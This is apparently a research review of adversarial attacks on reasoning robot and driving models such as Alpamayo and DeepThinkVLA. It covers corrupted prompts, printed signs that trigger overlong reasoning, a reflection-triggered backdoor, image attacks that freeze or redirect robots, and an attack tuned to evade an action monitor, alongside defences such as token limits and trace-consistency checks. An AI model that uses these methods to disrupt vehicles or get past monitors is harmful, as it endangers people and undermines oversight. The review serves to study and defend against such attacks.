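The navigation commands that Alpamayo 1.5 accepts are a more realistic target, because they change during a drive and may come from another system. Corrupting them worked about as well as corrupting the main prompts. It changed the trace as a whole in 36.3% of samples (42.2% for the main prompts) and degraded the path in 12.4% (11.5% for the main prompts).

### Recorded scenes and simulated drives

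The researchers tested the attack in two settings. In the open-loop setting, the model plans a path for a recorded scene, and the plan does not affect what happens next. They tried up to 100 corrupted versions of the text on each of 195 such samples, stopping at the first success. The attack success rate is therefore the share of samples in which at least one version worked.

In the closed-loop setting, the model drives a simulated car through 50 clips, and each movement changes what the cameras show next. The attacker gets no retries. At every step, the model receives one randomly corrupted text and acts on the result.

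To score the reasoning, a language model split each trace into four parts: the object that matters, its relation to the car, the implied risk and the planned response. In a trace about slowing to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, for example, the object is that vehicle and the risk is a collision. The language model then rated, from 0 to 1, how much the meaning of each part differed from the trace for the clean text. An attack counted as successful if the rating passed a threshold.

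Paths needed a different measure, because the model's normal path isn't perfect either. The researchers compared both paths with the recorded one:

excess error = d(corrupted, recorded) − d(clean, recorded)

Here d is the distance between two paths. An open-loop attack succeeded if the excess averaged more than 1 metre. A closed-loop attack succeeded if the car's position was more than 0.5 metres worse for at least four steps in a row.

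| Setting | What changed | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop, up to 100 tries | Object's relation to the car | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| Open loop, up to 100 tries | Planned response | 83.2% | 42.9% |
| Open loop, up to 100 tries | Trace as a whole | 83.6% | 42.2% |
| Open loop, up to 100 tries | Path degraded | 33.6% | 11.5% |
| Closed loop, one try per step | Reasoning, range over targets | 48–62% | 40–44% |
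| Closed loop, one try per step | Path degraded | 72% | 48% |

The 89% for reasoning in the paper's abstract is an open-loop result for one part of the trace, and successful attacks on that part took 6.8 tries on average. The abstract is easy to misread because it gives this figure and the 72% for paths in a single phrase that ends with "closed-loop simulation". The highest closed-loop figure for reasoning in the main text is 62%. An appendix gives closed-loop rates of 76% to 90% under what it calls the default scoring rule, and these rates are hard to reconcile with the main text.

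Paths appear more vulnerable in the closed loop partly because small errors build up as the car drives, and partly because the criterion for a successful attack is easier to meet. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 3 metres reduced the attack success rate from 72% to 32% for Alpamayo 1 and from 48% to 20% for Alpamayo 1.5.

### Wrong reasoning often left the driving unchanged

Changes in the reasoning trace were only weakly correlated with changes in the path. Many corrupted texts altered the trace but hardly moved the path, and others moved the path a long way with little change to the trace. The four parts of the trace, however, tended to change together.

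The results for collisions were similar. When an open-loop attack changed Alpamayo 1's reasoning, the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell by between 0.53 and 1.36 percentage points, depending on which part of the trace was changed. For Alpamayo 1.5, it stayed the same or rose by up to 1.41 points. Teymoorianfard and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the newer model more robust overall but more prone to dangerous failures when an attack succeeds. The numbers are too small to support this. An attack on Alpamayo 1.5's planned response succeeded in about 84 of the 195 samples, so a rise of 1.19 points amounts to one scene.

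Attacks that degraded the path raised the collision rate more, by 5.81 percentage points for Alpamayo 1 (roughly four scenes) and 10.68 for Alpamayo 1.5 (roughly two). Some increase was almost inevitable, because the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it moved the path further from the one a car had actually driven.

Alpamayo's design helps explain the weak correlation. According to Jeon and colleagues, the part of the model that generates the path uses stored results from everything the language model has processed, including the images, the prompt and the trace. A corrupted prompt can therefore disturb the path without going through the trace. Jeon and colleagues also found that Alpamayo 1's paths were about as varied when they shared one trace as when each had its own, so ordinary variation in the trace apparently has little influence on the path.

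A weak correlation doesn't prove that the trace has no effect. Two traces can name different objects and both lead to braking, and random noise in either measurement would hide a real link. Manalu and colleagues used a better test of dependence by editing the trace while keeping the inputs fixed. The edits had a limited effect in both models.

In the closed loop, successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added about three or four collisions. Before six incidents in which Alpamayo 1 left the road, its reasoning had changed considerably, with an average rating of 0.51, while its position was only 0.03 metres worse than normal. Before its one wrong-lane incident, the pattern was reversed. The researchers warn against inferring causes from this, which would be hard anyway with so few incidents.

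### How much of the change is ordinary variation?

Alpamayo doesn't always produce the same trace for the same input. Jeon and colleagues report that it draws each token at random from a probability distribution and starts each path from random numbers. The newer Alpamayo 2 Super works similarly, and NVIDIA's sample code for it turns on random sampling. Some traces would therefore differ from the reference even if nobody had altered the text.

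In the open-loop tests, Teymoorianfard and colleagues compared up to 100 corrupted runs with a single clean run. Suppose that a repeated clean run has a chance q of passing the threshold. The chance that at least one of 100 clean runs passes is

1 − (1 − q)^100

With q at 2%, this is 87%, about the same as the reported rates for Alpamayo 1. The obvious control is to run the clean text 100 times and score it as an attack. The paper describes no such test, so the share of its reported successes that would have happened without the attack is unknown.

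Several of their other results suggest that the corruption does have an effect. The share of samples in which the trace as a whole changed rose from 68.7% with the mildest corruption to 86.7% with the strongest. It also rose from 51.0% to 90.5% as the prompt grew from 12 tokens to 51, while path degradation rose from 15.4% to 53.0%. Ordinary variation should be about the same at every strength, so it can't account for these increases, though it could still account for a good part of the lower figures.

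In another experiment, malicious but correctly spelled prompts changed the trace only slightly, with average ratings of 0.12 to 0.15 for the trace as a whole. The planned paths were marginally closer to the recorded ones than with the neutral prompt. Two runs on clean text therefore usually agree fairly well. The researchers conclude that the models largely ignore malicious instructions if the text is clean. However, these figures are averages over clean runs, while the corrupted texts had up to 100 chances to produce one large change.

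The closed-loop scoring handles variation better, because it subtracts the error of an undisturbed drive through the same clip. But two undisturbed drives can also differ, and if the second one's error were half a metre larger for four steps, it would count as a successful attack. Comparing pairs of undisturbed drives would have shown how often this happens.

### Cleaning the text

Teymoorianfard and colleagues propose a simple defence. Before the text reaches the model, a program converts it to lower case, removes symbols and extra spaces, and replaces each damaged word with the closest match from a small fixed vocabulary. It then restores basic formatting. They chose fixed rules over a language model because the rules add almost no delay.

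The defence roughly halved the attack's success against the trace as a whole, from 83.6% to 42.8%. The remaining rate is surprisingly high. Some words may have been too damaged to match, but part of the remainder may also be ordinary variation between runs, which cleaning cannot remove.

An even simpler solution for the fixed prompts is to ignore the incoming text and insert the correct sentences. Cleaning makes more sense for navigation commands, where the text varies but the vocabulary is small. It can't catch a correctly spelled command to turn the wrong way or stop attacks through the camera. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who knows the cleaning rules and looks for damage that the program would "correct" to the wrong word.

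### What a few extra tokens cost

A car that takes too long to reach the right decision can still crash. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured where Alpamayo 1.5 spends its time on a workstation graphics card. The model took 717 milliseconds to turn camera images into a path. Writing the trace, usually about 16 tokens long, took 272 milliseconds of that, at 56.4 tokens per second. The path generator can't start until the trace is finished, so every extra token delays the new path by about 18 milliseconds.

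At speed v, a car that waits for n extra tokens travels an additional distance of

d = v · n / 56.4

In the following table, only the token rate is a measurement. The speeds and the numbers of extra tokens are illustrative.

| Extra tokens | Added delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (the trace doubles) | 0.28 s | 3.9 m | 7.9 m |
| 50 | 0.89 s | 12.3 m | 24.6 m |
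| 200 | 3.55 s | 49 m | 98 m |

The car stays under control over this distance because each Alpamayo path covers 6.4 seconds, so it can keep following the previous one. The danger is that something may have changed since that path was planned, such as a child stepping into the road. A trace of about 360 tokens would take the full 6.4 seconds to write, and by then the car would have reached the end of its previous path.

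Whether a delay matters also depends on how much time the system has to spare. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, give a simple model. If an attack makes one stage A times slower, and that stage normally takes up a share f of the total time T, the whole system becomes slower by a factor of

1 + f(A − 1)

It misses a deadline D only if A is greater than 1 + (D/T − 1)/f. With Li and colleagues' figures for Alpamayo 1.5 and an illustrative deadline of one second, the path would still arrive in time, after 989 milliseconds, if the trace took twice as long.

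NVIDIA's own software is much faster but leaves less room for delay, because it takes 99 milliseconds and *Alpamayo-R1* describes 100 as the typical limit for real-time driving. If writing the trace took 38% of that time, as it did in Li and colleagues' measurements, a single extra token could break the limit. That share varies with the hardware and software, and *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 78.5% for Alpamayo 1.

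Faster software reduces the delay. Li and colleagues cut the total time for Alpamayo 1.5 to 151 milliseconds and the time for the reasoning trace to 58 milliseconds. A small auxiliary model guesses several tokens at once, and the main model only checks them. This works well because driving traces are short and formulaic. If an attacker provoked long and unusual text, the small model would probably guess wrong more often, so the speed-up would be smaller when there was more text to generate.

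### Longer traces and missing traces

Teymoorianfard and colleagues also counted how often corrupted text at least doubled the length of Alpamayo's trace, and how often the model wrote no trace at all:

| Open-loop result, up to 100 tries | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trace at least twice as long | 24.8% | 10.2% |
| No trace | 4.7% | 8.8% |

For Alpamayo 1, a successful slowdown took about 32 tries on average. These slowdowns may also reflect ordinary variation, since a model that usually writes 16 tokens may sometimes write 32 without interference, especially over 100 attempts. The researchers did confirm that Alpamayo 1's time per decision rises linearly with the number of tokens.

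An attacker can't try 32 texts on a moving car before each decision. In the closed-loop test, which allowed one try per step, the researchers used a much lower threshold for a slowdown: a trace at least 25% longer than normal for at least four steps in a row. This happened in four clips (8%) for Alpamayo 1 and ten (20%) for Alpamayo 1.5. A 25% increase is four tokens, which take 0.07 seconds at Li and colleagues' token rate. At 50 km/h, the car would travel about a metre in that time.

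The paper calls a missing trace a denial of service, which is misleading if it suggests that the car gets no path. The model evidently still planned one, because the researchers report collision rates for these cases. For Alpamayo 1.5, the path may be almost the same as with a trace, as it was when Manalu and colleagues deleted the trace. In that case, the missing trace mainly affects anyone who relies on it to monitor the car. No trace went missing in the closed-loop tests.

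### Signs that make a model overthink

Randomly corrupting a prompt is an unreliable way to lengthen a trace. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (July 2026), Han, Wu and Chen instead looked for text designed to cause delay. The attacker puts a readable sign in front of the camera. The sign poses a problem that competes with the driving task, and the model tries to solve both.

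The researchers searched for effective texts by testing them on Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters. They then tried the best four on new road images with Gemma 3 and two other models, Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL. A fixed prompt told each model to act as a driving assistant and give a one-sentence decision. The figures below show how many times longer a model took with the sign than without it.

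| Model | Four best texts, 3,000 images | Random text, 100 images | One optimized text, 100 images | Printed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 1.15–2.24 | 0.97 | 4.54 | 4.74 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.81–3.11 | 1.04 | 3.52 | 2.06 |
| Gemma 3 | 2.25–6.96 | 1.01 | 16.75 | 2.03 |

The random text is a useful control that the Alpamayo study lacks. It shows that a long sign alone doesn't slow the models. Ordinary variation can't explain the delays either, because each measurement on the 3,000 images is the median of three runs. The search never used Kimi-VL or Qwen3-VL, so the results for those models are the most relevant to an attacker who can't test on the target.

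The 100-image results are much higher than those for the full set, perhaps partly because Han and colleagues divided average times for the 100 images, which gives more weight to a few extremely slow answers. The full-set results are a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

In one example, a model with a random text in view wrote 115 tokens and answered after 8.2 seconds. With the optimized text, it wrote 714 tokens and took 47.7 seconds. It detected that the child mentioned on the sign wasn't in the picture, went back over its reasoning, and then went through similar loops before selecting an action.

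For the physical test, the researchers printed a sign on A3 paper and placed it about 1.9 metres from a camera on a small robotic vehicle in an office. All three models took at least twice as long. The test shows that a camera can pick up the text well enough to cause a delay. Because the vehicle stood still, the test doesn't show what happens on a road, where a car may pass a sign within seconds.

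None of these models is a VLA. They answer in words and produce no motion, and a model that needs eight seconds for an ordinary answer would be too slow to steer a car. Alpamayo has learned to write about 16 tokens in a fixed style, which probably makes it harder to trigger long reasoning. Han and colleagues expect models that keep strictly to their task, or that reason less, to be less susceptible. A robot that uses an off-the-shelf vision-language model as its planner, as DexGraspVLA does, seems more vulnerable.

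Attackers can also build the delay into a model during training. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such an attack on driving models, including a version of Qwen2-VL. These models, too, answer in text, and the attack makes their answers overlong when a certain reflection appears in the camera image. Their accuracy on normal images hardly changes, so an ordinary test wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

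### Freezing a robot that writes no trace

Attackers can also stop a reactive policy from acting. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes faint changes to the camera image so that a robot arm stays still whatever the user tells it to do. Most VLAs can output a token that means "do nothing" or that ends the sequence of actions, and the attack pushes the model towards that token. To make one image work for many instructions, the researchers optimized it against reworded instructions chosen because they were especially hard to defeat.

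They tested, on all four LIBERO suites, three policies that write no reasoning trace. An attack counted as successful if the image consistently paralysed the policy when the policy received the original instruction.

| Policy | Random noise | Attack designed for one instruction | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0.0% | 20.1% | 73.3% |
| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 17.0% | 95.4% |
| π0 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 59.8% |

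The full attack averages 76.2%. It could change each colour value by at most 4 levels out of 255, half the limit in the main setting of Trinh and colleagues' comparison. With a limit of 1 level, the attack on SpatialVLA almost never worked.

Freezing a robot has an advantage over redirecting it, because the camera's view stays the same when the arm doesn't move, so the attacker's image keeps working. Wang and colleagues add that people may mistake a motionless robot for one that has finished its task or is waiting for a command. But the attacker needs the model's weights and access to the camera data, and all the tests were in simulation.

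Gu and colleagues classify this as denial of action, not as a latency attack, because the policy takes no longer to compute its output, which is to do nothing. The practical effect is much the same, since the robot doesn't move when it should. An attacker therefore doesn't need a reasoning trace to stop a robot.

The trace adds a way to make the computation itself take longer, but only if the trace's length can vary. MolmoAct's trace has an almost fixed length, so an attacker could hardly extend it. Latent reasoning isn't automatically safer, because an image that kept RD-VLA's successive passes from agreeing could make its hidden computation run longer. Nobody appears to have tried this on a robot, but Gu and colleagues describe similar attacks on other networks that vary their computation with the input.

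Attacks can also slow the reactions of software that has no language model. SlowTrack, an attack that Gu and colleagues review, used false objects to overload the program a car uses to follow objects from one camera frame to the next. The whole camera system became 28.4 times slower on average, and the car crashed in about 95% of simulated runs.

### Keeping delays short

The most direct protection is a hard limit on the number of tokens. In a model that writes one token at a time, each token takes one step of computation, so limiting the length of the trace also limits the time spent on it. The limit works whether the cause is a sign, a corrupted prompt or a backdoor, without anyone having to detect the attack first. Gu and colleagues contrast it with prompting a model to be brief and with training that favours short answers, which both reduce the average length but don't guarantee a maximum.

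Alpamayo 1 already stops at a maximum length, according to Jeon and colleagues, but the protection this gives depends on how tight the limit is. Gu and colleagues cite a study of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 of which had limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far above their normal output length. A driving model with such a limit could spend around nine seconds on one trace at the speed Li and colleagues measured. With an illustrative limit of 40 tokens, the extra delay would be at most 0.43 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 6 metres.

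A tight limit also cuts off legitimate reasoning, and a model may need the most words in the rare, complicated scenes that engineers gave it a trace to handle. An attacker who fills the trace with irrelevant text could still prevent the model from reaching its decision before the cut-off. The attack then causes an incomplete trace instead of a delay, and the harm depends on how much the path relies on the trace. Alpamayo 1.5 drives almost the same without a trace, so its limit could probably be strict.

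Han and colleagues suggest monitoring the start of the answer and switching to a smaller model if the answer seems likely to be long. In their search, a score based on the first 32 tokens predicted the total delay fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This would help a planner that writes hundreds of tokens, but it would come too late for Alpamayo, whose normal trace ends after about 16.

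Engineers can also separate the reasoning from the control loop. Li and colleagues mention driving systems in which a slow vision-language model advises a fast planner. If the advice is late, the planner keeps using the last advice it received and can still brake for an obstacle it detects itself. The attacker can then make the car follow outdated advice, such as staying in a lane that has since closed, but can't delay every steering command.

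Alpamayo combines both jobs in one model, so a developer would have to add the fast controller and decide what it does when no new path arrives. If the controller stops the car, a delay is less likely to lead to a collision, but anyone who can slow the reasoning can then stop the car.

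## Reasoning and reactive policies under the same attacks

Reactive policies are already easy to break. By late 2024, researchers could make a reactive policy fail every simulated task by placing a patch in the camera's view. Testing whether a reasoning trace adds a weakness therefore requires comparing the two kinds of policy under the same attack. Two studies from 2026 attack both kinds, one through the instruction and the other through the camera.

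### How far attacks get without a trace

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, attacked OpenVLA with a small, colourful patch that hid neither the robot nor the objects. They designed patches for three goals: to push the robot's actions as far as possible from the correct ones, to turn the gripper away from its proper direction, and to hold chosen parts of the movement at a fixed value. They made some patches on a model trained in simulation and others on a model trained on recordings of real robots, then tested both sets on LIBERO. The table gives average failure rates:

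| Patch | Made on the simulation model | Made on the real-robot model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Largest deviation | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong direction | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| Position held at a fixed value | 100% | 86.6% |

The attacker hardly needed the specialised goals. In simulation, a standard attack that only pushes the output away from the correct action made the robot fail 99.8% of the time. On a real arm, the largest-deviation patch succeeded in more than 43% of 100 trials. The attack that holds the position at a fixed value is targeted by design, but it still counted as a success whenever the robot failed the user's task.

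Later patches also work on newer models. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), Lu, Yu and colleagues used OpenVLA to make a patch that cut task success from 98.25% to 5.75% on a version of OpenVLA's successor, OpenVLA-OFT. They didn't use the successor's weights, although the two models are closely related. Han and colleagues did use the target's weights in their main test, and their patch, which looks more like an ordinary picture, made OpenVLA fail on every LIBERO suite. Their printed patch also stopped a real robot arm while it was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm resumed when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back.

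If an attack makes a reactive policy fail every time, a reasoning VLA can't do worse under the same attack. To reveal a difference, researchers need a weaker attack or one with a more demanding goal than making the policy fail.

### The same edited instructions

The automated attacker in *SABER* is weaker. Its edits to the instruction average 13 characters when the goal is failure, and it trained only against π0.5. The researchers then tested it on six models, two of which they class as reasoning models, using tasks it had not trained on. A second attacker, trained separately, tried to cause more collisions, excessive forces and similar violations.

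| Model | Reasoning | Success, normal | Success, edited | Loss on LIBERO-Goal, points | Violations, times normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | no | 91.7% | 65.0% | 46.7 | 1.17 |
| π0.5 | no | 96.7% | 80.0% | 46.7 | 1.27 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | no | 98.3% | 83.3% | 46.7 | 1.21 |
| X-VLA | no | 86.7% | 66.7% | 33.3 | 1.31 |
| InternVLA-M1 | yes | 95.0% | 75.0% | 53.3 | 1.31 |
| DeepThinkVLA | yes | 95.0% | 70.0% | 66.7 | 1.76 |

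The reactive models lost 19.6 points on average, and the reasoning models lost 22.5. With about 60 episodes per model, the difference amounts to less than two episodes per model. On LIBERO-Goal, where the robot depends most on the text, both reasoning models lost more than any reactive one. This might be a real effect, but the evidence is 15 episodes per model across three tasks. DeepThinkVLA failed in ten of its 15 episodes, and three of the reactive models failed in seven each.

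DeepThinkVLA also had the largest rise in violations, from 557 to 979 per episode. X-VLA, which is reactive, ended with more (1,035) because it started from a higher number. InternVLA-M1's violations rose by the same factor as X-VLA's, so the larger increase seems specific to DeepThinkVLA rather than general to reasoning models. The attacks did not target the trace, and the researchers leave attacks on the reasoning process to future work.

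### Three models and one set of camera attacks

In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, the fullest comparison so far, Trinh and colleagues attacked the camera images of three policies: OpenVLA-OFT, which writes no reasoning trace; DeepThinkVLA, which reasons in text; and RD-VLA, which reasons in hidden vectors. The figures below are task success rates, most of them measured over 600 simulated episodes. The allowance is the most the attack could change each colour value, out of 255.

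| Attack | OpenVLA-OFT (no trace) | DeepThinkVLA (text) | RD-VLA (latent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Strong random noise | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| One-step gradient attack, allowance 8 | 83.5% | 55.8% | 65.2% (transferred) |
| Ten-step gradient attack, allowance 4 | 35.2% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| Ten-step gradient attack, allowance 8 | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |

RD-VLA is clearly the weakest. Its 65.2% under the one-step attack isn't comparable with the other figures in that row, because the researchers computed the attack images to fool DeepThinkVLA and then showed them to RD-VLA. The ten-step results suggest that an attack designed for RD-VLA would probably have done more harm.

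The ranking of the other two models depends on the attack. Under random noise, their results do not differ significantly (a gap of 3.7 points, p = 0.30). The reactive model does better against the one-step attack and much worse against the ten-step one.

When Trinh and colleagues added noise to the motor commands instead of the image, all three models failed at about the same noise level. Each succeeded in at least 76% of trials at a noise level of 0.1 and at most 9% at 0.5. No reasoning design can correct a disturbance that enters after the model has chosen its action until at least the next camera image.

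### Why the ranking changes with the attack

Random noise tests how sensitive a model is to poor images, while a gradient attack searches for the model's weaknesses. The one-step version computes the gradient once, on the clean image, and moves every pixel the full distance in the direction it gives. This works only if the gradient stays roughly the same along the way. The ten-step version takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

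A larger allowance hardly strengthened the one-step attack on OpenVLA-OFT. The model's success rate was 83.8% at 4 levels, 83.5% at 8 and 84.5% at 16. An attack with ten smaller steps reduced it to 35.2% at only 4 levels, so the first measurement of 83.5% evidently reflects a weak attack more than a robust model. Trinh and colleagues attribute the gap to curvature in the function that the attack tries to maximize. They tried to rule out uninformative gradients as the cause, but concede that their check used few random variations per step.

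By contrast, the extra attack steps gained almost nothing against DeepThinkVLA. At an allowance of 4, success was 75.0% after one step and 75.5% after ten. The model may be robust, or the ten-step attack may have been bad at finding its weaknesses.

One result in the paper's appendix supports the second explanation. The researchers modified the ten-step attack to avoid unusual-looking movements and so evade a monitor. Ignoring the monitor's verdicts, DeepThinkVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Object was 68.0% under the ordinary attack and 48.7% under the modified one. If the ordinary attack had been close to the best possible, an extra restriction should not have made it more damaging. On LIBERO-Spatial the change was small, from 64.7% to between 60.7% and 64.0%. The overall figure of 49.8% is therefore best read as an upper limit on DeepThinkVLA's success rate against a capable attacker.

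DeepThinkVLA's lead over OpenVLA-OFT also depends on the task. Under the ten-step attack at an allowance of 8, DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 63.3% of LIBERO-Spatial episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 10.0%. On the longer tasks of LIBERO-Long, DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 18.0% and OpenVLA-OFT in 11.3%.

### The attack didn't aim at the trace

According to the appendix, the researchers computed the gradient for DeepThinkVLA by letting the model write its trace for the clean image, then holding that trace fixed while they searched for pixel changes that would move the action tokens away from their normal values. They then gave the altered image to the complete model, which wrote a new trace before acting. The paper describes this procedure for the one-step attack and doesn't describe a different one for the ten-step attack.

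So the attack targeted only the actions, and any damage to the trace was a side effect. In *TRAP*, Huang and colleagues redirected robots far less often when they attacked only the actions. Making a robot fail is easier than redirecting it, so the effect may differ in size here. But an attacker who also targeted the trace could presumably push DeepThinkVLA below 49.8%.

The pixel changes were also tuned to work alongside the clean trace, but the model then wrote a different one. Under the one-step attack, the new traces differed in wording but stayed close in meaning, with a similarity of 0.90 to 0.92 out of 1. OpenVLA-OFT writes no text between the image and the action, so this mismatch doesn't handicap attacks on it.

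The new traces may have added to the damage, since larger changes in the trace went with larger changes in the action (a correlation of 0.44). But a stronger disturbance of the image would probably change both, even if neither caused the other.

### Does longer latent reasoning compound errors?

RD-VLA passes its hidden vectors through the same block of the network up to a dozen times or more. Trinh and colleagues suspected that every pass magnified the effect of a disturbed image, which would make longer reasoning more fragile. They measured this with an amplification ratio:

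ρ = average change in the action / size of the change in the image

Under random noise, the ratio was 4.61 for RD-VLA and 0.56 for OpenVLA-OFT, a difference of a factor of 8.22. If each of twelve passes had multiplied the error by the same amount L to produce that factor, then L¹² = 8.22 and L is about 1.192. Going from 8 passes to 12 should then multiply the error by 1.192⁴, or about 2.0.

When the researchers ran the ten-step attack, the ratio was 48.70 with 8 passes and 48.96 with 12, so the error grew by a factor of only 1.005. They conclude that the fragility is a fixed property of the architecture and doesn't build up with depth.

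This test is weaker than it looks, because the error had probably reached a ceiling. When the researchers doubled the allowance from 4 levels to 8, the average change in RD-VLA's action rose only from 1.510 to 1.536. If doubling the disturbance barely changes the error, extra passes might not change it either, even in a loop that magnifies small errors. The researchers report this levelling off but treat it as support for their conclusion. The prediction of 2.0 was also based on random noise, while the test used a gradient attack. A test with faint noise, well below the level at which the robot always fails, would be more informative.

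Their conclusion may still be right, because of how RD-VLA works. According to Tur and colleagues, training with a varying number of passes teaches the hidden vectors to settle on a stable result. A simple illustration is a loop that keeps a fraction λ of its previous error and adds the same new error δ from the image each time. After K passes, the total error is

e = δ(1 − λ^K) / (1 − λ)

When λ is one half, the error is 1.99δ after 8 passes and 2.00δ after 12. The loop doubles the error, but passes after the eighth add almost nothing. RD-VLA's normal performance levels off in the same way. Tur and colleagues measured 92.6% success with 8 passes and 93.0% with 12.

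Shortening the loop to 4 passes did not protect RD-VLA, which still failed every task under the ten-step attack. It also lowered the success rate without an attack to 72.8%.

### Switching the text trace off

Trinh and colleagues also ran DeepThinkVLA with an empty trace, keeping the weights and everything else the same. This removes the differences in size and design that complicate the three-model comparison.

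| DeepThinkVLA | No noise | Strong random noise |
|---|---|---|
| With its trace | 93.0% | 92.7% |
| With an empty trace | 92.7% | 91.2% |

The difference under noise is 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.35). A second analysis matched 700 pairs of episodes and put the benefit of the trace between −0.6 and 3.5 points. The trace therefore has little effect on how well this model performs with a noisy image. The paper's appendix attributes DeepThinkVLA's robustness to error correction by its reasoning, but this experiment doesn't support that explanation.

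However, noise hardly harmed the model in either mode, so there was almost no damage for the trace to prevent or worsen. The ten-step attack, which halved DeepThinkVLA's success, would have been a better test, but the researchers didn't run it with the trace off. An empty trace is also unlike anything the model normally sees.

Yin and colleagues made a cleaner version of this comparison with DeepThinkVLA, though without an attacker. They trained a second model with the same architecture and the same reinforcement learning but no reasoning traces at any stage. It succeeded in 93.8% of LIBERO episodes, compared with 97.0% for the model with traces. Most of the difference came from LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Long.

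Yin and colleagues also tested the models with changed limits on the robot's joints. The full model lost 24.4 points, and 27.7 when they masked its trace. An earlier version, which had learned its traces only by imitation, lost 32.0 points, almost the same as the 31.6 lost by the reactive model it was built from. They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning made the trace influence the actions. But the 3.3-point difference from masking the trace is small, and restricted joints are a very different problem from a manipulated camera image.

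### Too many differences for three models

The comparison includes only one model for each type of reasoning, and Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe these models, not whole families. They tried to add a second text-reasoning model, by Zawalski and colleagues, but the version they retrained never completed a task.

The three models also differ in size and in how they produce actions. DeepThinkVLA chooses among 2,048 bins for each movement dimension, while the other two output continuous values. A slight disturbance may therefore leave DeepThinkVLA's choice unchanged, which could explain part of its advantage over OpenVLA-OFT independently of its reasoning trace.

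The researchers try to separate latent reasoning from other causes by pointing out that RD-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT use the same family of vision-language model. This is only a partial control, because RD-VLA, which Tur and colleagues built on a language model with half a billion parameters, is about one-fourteenth the size of OpenVLA-OFT. The researchers reply that vulnerability doesn't follow size, since the medium-sized DeepThinkVLA held up best. But size could matter alongside other differences, and three models are too few to separate their effects.

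Even the ranking of the same two models can change between studies. On tasks with reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, a variant of the benchmark, Trinh and colleagues measured 72.5% success for DeepThinkVLA and 85.0% for OpenVLA-OFT, while Yin and colleagues report 84.5% for DeepThinkVLA and 79.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. Trinh and colleagues' figures come from only 16 tasks, which may explain the disagreement. Depending on which study they read, readers could conclude that a text trace makes a robot more or less sensitive to wording.

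### Does hiding the reasoning help?

RD-VLA's reasoning is latent, so there is no text for an attacker to read or rewrite, and Trinh and colleagues could not run their name-swapping attack on it. An attacker who had broken into the software could in principle alter the hidden vectors instead.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't protect a model from changes in its camera images. RD-VLA was the easiest of the three models to disrupt through those images. Even without an attacker, changing only the background textures cut its success rate from 92.5% to 12.1%, while DeepThinkVLA still succeeded 76.2% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 77.5%. All three performed poorly when the robot started from an unusual position.

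These results count against choosing RD-VLA for its security, but they don't show that latent reasoning is fragile in general. Testing that would require comparing RD-VLA with an equally small model trained from the start without a loop. Running RD-VLA with a single pass isn't a suitable substitute, because Tur and colleagues found that it then completes only 8.4% of tasks even without interference.

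Latent reasoning also removes the chance to inspect a plan, which Trinh and colleagues consider the text trace's only measurable contribution to safety.

### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet published the fair test, an adaptive attack on one model with its trace on and off. DeepThinkVLA would be a good candidate because it already has two controls, the ordinary model with an empty trace and the version that Yin and colleagues trained without traces. The empty trace keeps the weights the same but gives the model an unfamiliar input. Training without traces avoids that problem but changes the weights. If the results were the same with both controls, neither flaw would be a likely explanation.

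Against the version with a trace, the attacker should try to change the actions, the trace, or both, and the researchers should count whichever works best. The model would also have to regenerate its trace during the search, so that the attack doesn't rely on an outdated one.

Both versions might fail almost every time, so failure alone is too crude a measure. The experiment should also count how often the robot does something the attacker chose, such as picking up the wrong object. LIBERO-Goal is the natural place to start because the image alone doesn't reveal the task.

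A university group could run a study of this size. Trinh and colleagues used about 635 hours of computing on A100 graphics cards for their whole study. They calculate that around 700 matched pairs of episodes are enough to detect a difference of roughly five points.

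## Using the trace to detect an attack

Defenders may be able to stop some attacks before the robot moves by having a program read its reasoning trace. The program runs a consistency check, which compares the trace with either the user's instruction, to test whether the robot is planning the right task, or the action, to test whether the robot is carrying out its plan. If the two disagree, the program raises an alarm.

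The two checks detect different problems. Suppose the user asks for a carrot, and there is also a knife on the table:

| What happens | Trace against instruction | Trace against action |
|---|---|---|
| Trace names the knife, arm goes for the knife | alarm | no alarm |
| Trace names the carrot, arm goes for the knife | no alarm | alarm |
| Trace names the knife, arm goes for the carrot | alarm | alarm |
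| An attacker changes the instruction to "knife" and the robot obeys | no alarm | no alarm |

Neither check can detect a forged instruction unless the program has a clean copy of what the user said.

### Comparing the trace with the request

Huang and colleagues built a detector for their own printed-pattern attack. It compares the trace with the instruction, and it works differently for each of their three models because the models produce different kinds of trace.

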